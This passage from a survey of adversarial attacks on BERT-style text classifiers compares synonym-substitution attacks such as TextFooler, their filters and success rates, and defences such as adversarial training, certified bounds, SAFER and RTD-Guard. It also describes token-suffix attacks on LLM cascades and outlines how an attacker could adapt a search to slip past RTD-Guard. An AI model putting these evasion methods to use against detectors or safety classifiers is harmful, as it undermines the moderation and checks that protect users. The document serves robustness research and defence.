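| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 166 |
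| IMDB (long film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 0.86 | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 0.74 | 827 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 0.57 | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 18.5% | 0.45 | 60 |

Older kinds of network did even worse. On IMDB, TextFooler lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network, which reads a text a few words at a time, from 89.2% to zero by changing seven or eight words per review. Jin and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are generally harder to attack. But BERT also differs from the older networks in its design and training, so accuracy may not be why it is harder to attack.

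### Text length and the task

A longer text gives the attack more words to try, and each swap alters a smaller share of the text. But length alone doesn't determine how many changes the attack needs. TextFooler changed about 13 words in an average IMDB review and 21 in an average Yelp review, although the IMDB reviews are longer.

The similarity scores mostly reflect how many words changed. When Jin and colleagues fitted a straight line to the two measures, the share of words changed accounted for 94% of the variation in similarity on the classification tasks and 97% on the sentence-pair tasks. They take this as a sign that both measures are useful, but it also means that the similarity score adds little information beyond the share of words changed. IMDB's high score of 0.86 may mostly reflect that 94% of the words stayed the same.

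SNLI was the easiest dataset to attack, and one or two word swaps were usually enough to change the model's prediction. A single word can decide the answer, as when *girl* replaces *kid*, so a swap is also more likely to change the correct label.

Fake news was the hardest dataset to attack, although its articles are by far the longest. Jin and colleagues found it easy to use TextFooler to make the model call a real article fake, but much harder to do the reverse. They say only that this matches intuition. One possible reason is that a few odd words can make a real report look unreliable, while a made-up story may show signs of being fake throughout.

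The overall success rate therefore overstates the threat from someone who wants to get fake news past a detector. Suppose half the articles are fake, BERT is equally accurate on both kinds, and every attack on a real article succeeds. The 19.3% of articles that BERT still labels correctly after the attack would all be fake. TextFooler would have succeeded on only about 60% of the fake articles that BERT had caught, compared with 80.3% overall.

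### Texts that fool one model seldom fool another

Jin and colleagues also tested whether texts that had fooled one model would fool two others. On IMDB, BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the reviews that had fooled the convolutional network, close to its usual accuracy of 90.9%. A recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, correctly labelled 85.1% of the reviews that had fooled BERT, compared with its usual 89.8%.

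More adversarial texts transferred between models on SNLI. Two older models, InferSent and ESIM, correctly classified 58.2% and 54.6% of the altered pairs that had fooled BERT, compared with their ordinary accuracies of 84.3% and 86.5%. Some of their apparent errors may be correct answers, because the alterations may have changed the pair's true label. The comparison is also rough because the paper doesn't report how either model did on the original versions of the same pairs.

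Jin and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that texts made to fool BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best to other models. The convolutional network correctly classified 84.1% of the reviews that had fooled BERT but only 74.9% of those that had fooled the recurrent network. InferSent likewise did better on texts that had fooled BERT than on those that had fooled ESIM.

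### The same attack with stricter filters

Morris and colleagues tested how often TextFooler would succeed if its filters allowed only changes that people find acceptable. They built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but uses new filter thresholds that they set with the help of paid online workers.

Morris and colleagues began by setting the word threshold. Workers saw pairs of words and rated whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on these ratings, Morris and colleagues chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler's released program.

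With the word threshold fixed, the researchers generated texts at five sentence thresholds, from 0.95 to 0.99. Ten workers rated each of 100 texts per threshold, and at 0.98 they agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning. This threshold applies to scores from a version of BERT trained to measure sentence similarity, so it is not directly comparable with the minimum of 0.88 that TextFooler's program sets for USE scores. The workers' judgements also varied, and at the chosen threshold of 0.98 an average of only 5.6 of the ten gave the most common answer for a text.

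Finally, they added LanguageTool. With all three filters in place, the attack rarely succeeded:

| Texts | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted | Meaning preserved (1 to 5), TextFooler | Meaning preserved (1 to 5), TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
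| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

Workers also found TFAdjusted's altered film reviews harder to spot. They correctly identified 58.8% of reviews in an equal mix of altered and original ones, compared with 69.2% for TextFooler. LanguageTool found no new errors in TFAdjusted's texts because the attack had already used it to reject any text with new errors.

To find out which filter mattered most, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time:

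| Filter removed | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Grammar | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% |

The word filter made the most difference on every dataset. Without it, the attack succeeded slightly more often on IMDB than the original TextFooler, even with the strict sentence threshold and the grammar check. This fits the evidence that sentence encoders are poor at detecting unsuitable word substitutions.

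The grammar check made little difference, perhaps because LanguageTool misses so many wrong verb forms.

### Greedy and genetic search under equal filters

The TextFooler paper reports a success rate of 95.8% on SNLI with InferSent as the target, compared with 70.0% for the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. But the genetic attack required word vectors to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, a stricter limit than TextFooler's, so the comparison doesn't show which search was better.

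Morris and colleagues ran both searches with the same filters on 1,000 short film reviews, with BERT as the target:

| Filters | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

With the same filters, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's search. Under the strict filters, its advantage was only 1.4 percentage points, or about a dozen reviews, and it used more than 160 times as many queries. Tightening the filters lowered the success rate of either search by more than 80 points. TextFooler's higher success rate in the original comparison therefore came from its looser filters.

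### What a failed attack leaves open

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are "relatively robust" to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. They add that their thresholds won't suit every purpose and that paraphrasing attacks might do better.

Strict filters can also reject good adversarial examples. In ten randomly chosen attacks on film reviews, TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. Some of the lost examples were poor, such as one that changed a "powerful" story to a "pompous" one. In another, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive. Most readers would probably still give that review its original label, but TFAdjusted found no change to it that passed the filters.

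BERT's apparent robustness also depends on whether the altered text has to keep its meaning or only its label. In the studies of human readers, between 69% and 92% of TextFooler's altered reviews kept their label. Multiplying these shares by the 86.6% success rate on short film reviews gives roughly 60% to 80%, far above TFAdjusted's 10.6%. The calculation is crude because the studies used different reviews and target models, but it suggests that most of TextFooler's successes on reviews are real errors by the model, even though many of the altered texts are poor paraphrases.

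A greedy search can also fail against a model that is vulnerable to another attack. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a RoBERTa model that detects machine-written text. A greedy attack that took replacement words from BERT found no useful swap in 49 of 50 texts. But replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets fooled the same detector on 41% of texts, until the software converted them back to standard letters.

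The paper infers that the detector relies on signals spread across the whole text and not on a few telltale words. If so, a greedy search may give up too soon. With two labels, a model's confidence depends on the difference $d$ between their raw scores:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

If $d$ is 6.9, the confidence is 99.9%. A swap that lowers $d$ by 0.5 reduces the confidence only to 99.8%, so a search that requires a clear drop would reject it. Yet 14 such swaps would bring the confidence below 50% and change the answer. The detector may well have been this confident, since simplifying one of the texts lowered its score by 0.997, so that score must have started near 1.

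### Tests on larger language models

Few recent papers run TextFooler directly against a large language model, and some of those are too small to be very informative. TextFooler needs confidence scores, which services that return only text don't provide.

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* reports an attack success rate of 93.75% against BERT and zero against Flan-T5, a Google model with about 250 million parameters. But BERT classified only 48 of the 100 film reviews correctly before the attack, which is worse than guessing between two labels, so its result is weak evidence of how robust a working classifier would be.

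The result for Flan-T5 is even weaker evidence. The model's accuracy before the attack was 35%, so if the test used 20 texts, as the paper's other small tests seem to have, TextFooler attacked only seven. Even if TextFooler could fool the model on a third of all texts, it would fail on all seven about 6% of the time.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge long answers to questions and found that texts altered by TextFooler lowered its performance by about 2.6%. TextFooler appears to have tested its changes on a smaller model, which was right only about 65% of the time, before GPT-4o received the finished texts. The small drop therefore suggests that the attack transferred poorly, but it doesn't show how well GPT-4o would withstand an attack that could query it.

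*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) tested an attack on GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-70B, both used as classifiers. In this attack, language models write the altered text and check that it is similar enough to the original. The paper recommends GPT-4o as the checker and concludes that success depends heavily on how capable the attacker's models are. A success rate from such an attack therefore reflects the models that write and check the text as well as the target model.

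### Specialised detectors

*SOGPTSpotter* (2026) tested detectors of ChatGPT-written answers on the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The attack replaced words with synonyms, using a method much like PWWS. It lowered the F1 scores of six existing detectors, with drops ranging from 4.5% for GPTZero to 7.8% for a detector based on GPT-2. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that ChatGPT wrote with the share of ChatGPT's answers that the detector flags.

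These drops are much smaller than the 72.3% success rate that *Iron Sharpens Iron* reports for TextFooler against another detector of machine-written text. But TextFooler tailored its changes to its target, whereas all the detectors in the newer test seem to have received the same altered answers. Paraphrasing hurt three of the six detectors, including GPTZero, more than synonyms did, so testing with synonyms alone would have made those three look more robust than they were.

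Synonym substitution is unsuitable for testing some detectors, such as the models for detecting malicious web requests that Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied in *WADBERT*. Changing one character in a request can change what it makes the website do, so a filter trained on English sentences can't identify which edits are harmless. Changing the order of the request's parameters is usually harmless. Reversing that order, with no search for a more effective edit, lowered the F1 scores of six other detectors by between 2.5 and 11.4 percentage points. The WADBERT model ignores the order by design, and its score did not change.

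### When a weak model answers first

Some services save money by sending each question to a cheap model first. In such a cascade, a small decision model checks whether the answer is good enough and passes the question to a stronger model if it isn't. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked cascades by adding a short string of tokens to the end of each text. They chose some tokens to make the cheap model answer wrongly and others to make the decision model accept the wrong answer.

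They used gradients to choose the tokens on a cascade of freely downloadable models, where the attack lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 21.0%. They then added the same strings to texts for commercial models, to which they had no internal access:

| Cascade, from cheapest to strongest model | Cascade's accuracy, before and after | Strongest model alone, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini, Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.0% → 74.5% | 94.0% → 88.0% |
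| Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0% → 75.5% | 92.0% → 89.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Kimi K2, GPT-5.1 | 92.0% → 72.5% | 95.0% → 90.0% |

The cascades lost far more accuracy than their strongest models did alone, because the decision model often accepted a wrong answer before the strongest model had seen the text. Each test used 200 texts, so a three-point drop is only six texts and could be partly chance. The cascades' drops of 15 points or more are much too large to be due to chance.

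These results are not comparable with TextFooler's because this attack didn't filter for meaning or fluency, and the added strings look like gibberish. Some strings also contain words relevant to the task. In the printed examples, the models had to classify headlines by whether they reported a rise or fall in the price of gold, and the strings included *climb*, *gain* and *rallies*. A reader would probably ignore the strings, but Sun and colleagues don't report testing this with readers.

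None of these papers runs TextFooler directly against GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, or tests the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The high success rates against BERT may not apply to these models. The small drops for GPT-4o and the stronger models in the cascades don't show that those models would resist a direct attack.

### Why rates from different papers cannot be ranked

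Even with the same attack, target model and kind of text, success rates vary enormously. These are all results for TextFooler's search against BERT on short film reviews:

| Test | Filters or limits | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, repeat of TextFooler | TextFooler's filters | 91.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | TextFooler's filters | 86.6% |
| Hou and colleagues | At most 25% of words changed | 82.8% |
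| Yoo and colleagues | Stricter filters | 17.0% |
| Morris and colleagues, TFAdjusted | Word threshold 0.9, sentence threshold 0.98, grammar check | 10.6% |

The first two tests used nominally the same filters, but their results differ by 4.5 percentage points. Separately trained copies of BERT or small differences between the programs could explain this. A new attack that beats a published TextFooler result by a few points may therefore be no better than TextFooler.

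A fair comparison of two attacks uses the same target model, texts, candidate words, filters and query limit for both, and changes only the search method. If a new attack's main contribution is different candidates or filters, people also have to judge its output, because a higher success rate might only mean that the attack changed the correct label of more texts.

*RL-ATTACK* shows how misleading borrowed figures can be. It compares its own results on SNLI with TextFooler's from 2019:

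| Attack on BERT, SNLI | After-attack accuracy | Queries | Words or tokens changed | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RL-ATTACK* | 2.0% | 13 | 5.1% | 0.65 |
| TextFooler | 4.0% | 60 | 18.5% | 0.45 |

The newer attack scores better on every measure, but it has no grammar filter, and for these results it was trained only to lower confidence in the correct label, with no weight on similarity. In one published success, it replaces the full stop after *people* with the letter *g*, which TextFooler could not do because it only swaps whole words.

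The two papers also seem to count changes differently. Both attacks alter only the second sentence of each pair, which averages about eight words, so a single swap typically changes about 12.5% of it. An average of 5.1% makes sense only if the count includes the first sentence. If the similarity score also covers both sentences, the unaltered one raises the score.

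## Defences and what they achieve

A developer can defend a text classifier by training it on adversarial texts or perturbed embeddings, proving that certain word swaps cannot change its answer, or screening incoming texts for altered words. Results for defences are as hard to compare as results for attacks, because any defence looks better against a weaker attack. In *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), Li, Xu and colleagues therefore ran the same tests on 11 defences for BERT. Their version of TextFooler could change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in an IMDB review, and make up to 50 queries per word.

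### Retraining on adversarial texts

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on the training data for short film reviews and SNLI, and collected the altered texts that fooled BERT. They added these to the training data with their original labels, retrained BERT and repeated the attack. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on the film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. TextFooler also had to change more words in each review, 21.0% instead of 16.7%.

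Morris and colleagues also added adversarial texts to the training data, using film reviews, and found no significant gain in robustness. From 9,595 training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial texts and TFAdjusted, their stricter version, produced 825. They trained five models with different random seeds on the original data and five on each enlarged set. Robustness varied a great deal between seeds, and even between successive passes through the same training data.

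They suspect that Jin and colleagues trained one model on each dataset and that the second happened to be more robust. The choice of test reviews can't explain the gain of 7.2 percentage points, because with 1,000 reviews per test it would typically shift the difference by only about 1.6 points. But that calculation leaves out random variation between training runs. The result from five seeds accounts for this variation, so it is the better evidence for film reviews.

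Li, Xu and colleagues nevertheless found larger gains than either team. Retraining raised after-attack accuracy from 19.1% to 38.6% on AG News and from 10.3% to 19.0% on IMDB. Their limits on the attack may explain part of the difference. If TextFooler has to change 35% of a news item's words to fool a retrained model, the attack fails under a 30% limit but succeeds without one. Retraining may therefore force many attacks to change more words but make few of them impossible.

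There are too many possible attacks to train on them all. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed each word only a few substitutes, but the median IMDB review still had $10^{31}$ altered versions. Retraining typically adds one of these versions, chosen because it fooled the old model, and the new model has different weak points.

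Attacking the model repeatedly during training deals with the second problem. When Hou and colleagues trained BERT against TextFooler this way, after-attack accuracy on SST-2 rose from 16.0% to 49.7%. However, ordinary accuracy fell from 93.1% to 88.2%, and the model had mostly learned to resist TextFooler, since it still got only 16.0% right against their own attack, TextGrad.

### Training against PGD

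PGD needs no synonyms and no search over words, so it can produce a fresh attack at every training step. The aim is to find parameters $\theta$ that do well even at the worst point near each text:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the PGD attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the result, averaged over the training texts.

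The drawback is cost. With three PGD steps, the trainer runs the model forward and backward three times to find the change and once more to learn from it. Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to waste less of this work. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings can also give the gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost, so FreeLB keeps both:

1. Add a small random change $\delta$ to the text's embeddings.
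2. Run the model forward and backward once, and store the gradient for the parameters.
3. Use the gradient for the embeddings to move $\delta$ by one PGD step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $K$ stored gradients.
5. Average them and update the parameters once.

With $K = 3$, the model learns from three perturbed versions of the text in three passes.

Zhu and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary text, and they raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. By contrast, training image classifiers against PGD usually lowers their accuracy, by as much as 10% to 15% on standard datasets.

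The tests by Li, Xu and colleagues show what this training does against TextFooler:

| Training | AG News, ordinary accuracy | AG News, after attack | IMDB, ordinary accuracy | IMDB, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| With adversarial texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 93.2% | 26.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
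| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |

FreeLB++ is a variant of FreeLB that drops the projection and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. The number and size of the steps therefore determine how far the embeddings can move. With it, TextFooler's success rate fell from 79.6% to 46.0% on AG News and from 88.8% to 51.0% on IMDB.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the larger distance. In a separate test of plain PGD training on AG News, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.1 doubled after-attack accuracy from 21.8% to 43.6%. Raising it to 1 added less than two points and gave the same result as setting no limit, presumably because the steps never went that far.

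### Why small shifts may not cover word swaps

A small ball around a text's embeddings contains no word swaps. If the nearest synonym's embedding is 1.0 away and the radius is 0.1, any protection against the swap must generalise to a point the model was not trained on.

Robustness to projected gradient descent can carry over to synonym swaps if training makes the model less sensitive in general. Say the correct label leads by 3 in raw score, the synonym is 1 unit away, and moving towards it lowers the lead by 4 per unit. One swap brings the lead to −1, and the answer changes. If training halves the slope to 2 all the way to the synonym, the lead is still 1 after the swap. But the training objective also allows the slope to be 2 only inside the training ball, here of radius 0.1, and return to 4 outside it. The swap then lowers the lead by $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 4 = 3.8$, and the attack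 still succeeds.

The experiments suggest that the protection carries over only partly. On AG News, FreeLB++ did far better than FreeLB against TextFooler, but slightly worse against BERT-Attack (41.8% compared with 43.9%). Hou and colleagues also trained with FreeLB without a projection, but took only two steps of 0.1 on SST-2. After-attack accuracy rose from 16.0% to 26.2% against TextFooler, but only from 6.0% to 7.3% against TextGrad.

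### The same training on larger language models

Researchers now use PGD training on models much larger than BERT. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin applied it to search models and to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. The largest reward model in their robustness tests was a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama. Each training step used a single PGD step.

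They then edited bad answers until the reward model scored them above good ones. When a masked language model proposed the edits, the attack on the standard model succeeded 99.3% of the time and needed an average of 48.6 edits. After PGD training, the figures were 98.0% and 65.8 edits. The attacker could make up to 512 edits with no filter on meaning, so the high success rates are weak evidence about short, careful attacks. The number of edits is more useful, and it rose by about a third. For a reranker, which orders search results, it rose only from 87.6 to 90.9.

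PGD training helped even less when the attacker inserted unrelated sentences. On the reranker, an inserted sentence raised a passage's score 21.1% of the time before the training and 20.1% after it. Training on passages with inserted sentences reduced this rate to 0.2%. Both kinds of training left ordinary performance the same or slightly better.

Tamber and colleagues describe less favourable results for models that generate text. PGD-style training has often made these models more resistant to several kinds of attack, but also somewhat less useful.

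### Proving that no listed swap works

Certified defences start from a list of permitted substitutes for each word and try to prove that no combination of them changes the model's answer.

Jia and colleagues do this with interval bounds. Take a review containing *boring*, with *dull* and *tedious* as its permitted substitutes, and give *dull* the embedding (2.6, 0.8) in the invented vocabulary. The three words' first numbers run from 2.0 to 3.2 and their second from −0.2 to 1.0, so all three lie in a box with those sides. The method finds the worst output that any point in the box could produce. The table does this for two simple models that answer "negative" if the result is above zero:

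| Input | Embedding | Model A: $x_1 - x_2$ | Model B: $x_1 + x_2 - 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *boring* | (2.0, 1.0) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| *dull* | (2.6, 0.8) | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| *tedious* | (3.2, −0.2) | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Worst point in the box | – | 1.0 | −0.7 |

Model A still outputs "negative" at its worst point, which proves that no listed swap can change its prediction. Model B also outputs "negative" for all three words, but the proof fails at its worst point, the corner (2.0, −0.2), which matches no word.

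Each layer of a network takes the previous layer's ranges as input, and the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues keep them narrow by training the model to lower the worst-case loss that the ranges allow, starting with small input ranges and gradually enlarging them. Their models reached 75% accuracy under attack on both IMDB and SNLI. Standard training gave 8% on IMDB and 41% on SNLI. Training on altered texts gave 35% and 71%, so their method had only a small advantage over it on SNLI.

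These were small networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found the bounds too loose to certify anything for BERT, because they grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Randomised smoothing avoids this because it uses only the model's outputs. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words at random with listed synonyms, runs the model on many such versions and combines the answers. Suppose the list for *boring* is *boring*, *dull*, *tedious* and *dreary*, and the list for *dull* is the same except that it has *blunt* instead of *dreary*. If an attacker changes *boring* to *dull*, three-quarters of the random draws can stay the same, so the vote for "negative" can fall by at most 25 percentage points. If it was 90%, it is still at least 65%, which is a majority, so the answer doesn't change.

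Two such swaps could change the draws in about 44% of cases ($1 - 0.75^2$). The vote might then fall to 46%, so the proof fails. *Text-CRS* (2023) refines the method by giving synonyms unequal chances of being drawn, since *excellent* and *admirable*, for example, are not equally similar to *good*.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the substitutions on the defender's list, and an attacker has no reason to keep to that list. If the list for *boring* omits *uninspired*, the proof does not cover a review that uses *uninspired*, or one with a misspelling or an extra sentence.

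Li, Xu and colleagues measured how much defences depend on using the attacker's synonym lists. When SAFER used the same lists as the attacker, BERT's after-attack accuracy on AG News was 46.6%. When it used lists from a different set of word vectors, accuracy was 31.8%. With the Dirichlet method, which trains on mixtures of listed synonyms, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 28.7%. The lists still overlapped a good deal, so an attacker using more distinct lists could probably reduce accuracy further.

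A list can also include unsuitable words. If a listed swap changes the correct label, a certificate guarantees that the model will get the altered text wrong.

SAFER also shows how a defence can look strong by hiding information from the attacker. Its after-attack accuracy of 31.8% comes from averaging the raw scores of the random versions. When Li, Xu and colleagues counted votes instead, accuracy rose to 78.6%. The votes were often almost unanimous, so a single swap hardly changed them and TextFooler had no scores to guide its search. An attack designed to work with only final labels might avoid this problem. Li, Xu and colleagues advise researchers to test with averaged scores.

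### S-GBT

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit how steeply a model's outputs can change and how sharply the steepness itself can change. For each output $F_i$, they compute a bound $M_{ij}$ on its slope with respect to input number $j$, and a bound $T_{ijk}$ on its curvature with respect to inputs $j$ and $k$. Training then penalises large values of both. A change $\delta$ in the embeddings can move the output by at most

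$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

The curvature term does not tighten this guarantee. $M$ already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and adding a second sum can only loosen it. Any benefit of penalising curvature must come from how the penalty changes the trained model.

Bouri and colleagues tested a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent one (BiLSTM) on IMDB and on Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics. These are the results for PSO, against which S-GBT did best:

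| Model and texts | Ordinary accuracy, standard | Ordinary accuracy, S-GBT | Under attack, standard | Under attack, S-GBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 89.7% | 79.4% | 1.4% | 92.3% |
| CNN, Yahoo | 72.6% | 63.3% | 4.9% | 90.7% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 89.1% | 88.4% | 0.3% | 92.4% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo | 74.7% | 66.4% | 6.5% | 89.8% |

The 90.7% is the share of texts that survived one particular attack. The paper calls it "certified robust accuracy", but nobody proved those texts safe against every listed swap. The figure counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, which were 63.3% of the Yahoo questions, so the model would be right on about 57% of all questions under attack.

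This makes the comparison with earlier work uncertain. The team's previous method, which limits only the slope, scored 67.3% in the same test. If that figure also counts only correctly classified texts, S-GBT is clearly better. But all the older methods scored below their own ordinary accuracy, as expected if their figures count every text. If they do, the comparable figures are 67.3% for the older method and 57% for S-GBT.

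S-GBT has formulas only for these two kinds of network, and the tests did not include TextFooler.

### Spotting replaced words

A detector can sit in front of an existing model and leave it unchanged. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a freely available language model that learned from a task much like catching TextFooler. During its training, a masked language model replaced some of the words in ordinary text, and ELECTRA had to say which ones. RTD-Guard uses it without further training:

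1. ELECTRA estimates how likely it is that each token is a replacement.
2. The program masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It queries the target model with the text as received and with the masked version.
4. It squares the change in the model's confidence in its first answer, and flags the text if the result exceeds a threshold.

A change in confidence of more than 0.3 is enough to pass the default threshold of 0.09. In one example, TextFooler-style swaps turned "fraud squad chief" into "hoax battalion leiter", and the target model changed its label for the news item from "Sci/Tech" to "World", with 54% confidence. When the suspicious tokens were masked, the model went back to "Sci/Tech" with 96% confidence. An unaltered text usually keeps its label when its suspicious tokens are masked, because its oddest words tend to be names and rare terms that have little effect on the label.

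The detection rates below are for a threshold that also flags 10% of unaltered texts:

| Attack on BERT | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| PWWS | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| BAE | 98.1% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| TFAdjusted | 100% | 96.3% | 100% |

Flagging texts with high perplexity caught only 40% to 70% of TextFooler's texts at the same rate of false alarms.

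A false-alarm rate of 10% is high if attacks are rare. Suppose TextFooler has altered 100 of every 10,000 news items. At that rate, RTD-Guard would catch about 97 of them but also flag 990 ordinary items, so only about one in 11 flagged items would be an attack.

### An attacker who knows about the detector

None of these tests used attacks designed to evade the detector. The RTD-Guard paper attributes the detector's success partly to adversarial texts tending to lie just past the point where the model changes its answer. TextFooler stops at the first swap that works, so undoing a few swaps is enough to reverse the result. On Yelp it changes 21 words on average, but masking five tokens still exposes nearly every attack.

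An attacker who knows this can keep swapping words to raise the model's confidence in the wrong label. If that confidence reaches 0.99 and masking five tokens lowers it only to 0.75, the squared change is 0.058 and the text passes at the default threshold.

The attacker can also run RTD-Guard, which needs only ELECTRA and the target's confidence scores. ELECTRA is free to download, and TextFooler already uses the scores. Adding the detection score to TextFooler's filters would make the search reject any text that RTD-Guard flags. This would take more queries and probably lower the success rate, and the extra swaps would make the text look odder to readers. Zhu, Li and colleagues did not test such an attack, so their detection rates apply only to attackers who don't adapt to the detector.

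### What the defences cost

| Defence | Main extra cost | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on adversarial texts | An attack on each training text | AG News: 94.5% → 94.4% |
| FreeLB++ | 30 passes per training update | AG News: 94.5% → 95.1% |
| Interval bounds (CNN) | Bounds for every layer in training | IMDB: 89.7% → 81.7% |
| SAFER | 100 runs of the model per text | AG News: 94.5% → 94.3% |
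| RTD-Guard | A second query and a run of ELECTRA | Model unchanged, but 10% of ordinary texts flagged |

Retraining on adversarial examples takes a lot of computation. AG News has 120,000 training items, and TextFooler needs an average of 357 queries for each, so attacking them all once would take about 43 million runs of the model. FreeLB++ slows training considerably but adds no computation when the model is used afterwards.

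SAFER loses little accuracy only under some settings. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* found that tuning SAFER for greater robustness lowered its ordinary accuracy from 96% to 82%, because the random swaps connect many unrelated words. The paper's own method certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews and 90.6% of Yelp reviews, again only for listed swaps.

RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds to check 2,444 news items, while BERT took 8.9 seconds to classify them once. RTD-Guard's false alarms can reduce the share of ordinary items that get a correct label by as much as a certified defence does. The BERT model in its AG News tests was right 92.5% of the time. If a service refused every flagged text, and false alarms were equally likely for right and wrong answers, about 83% of ordinary items would get a correct label.
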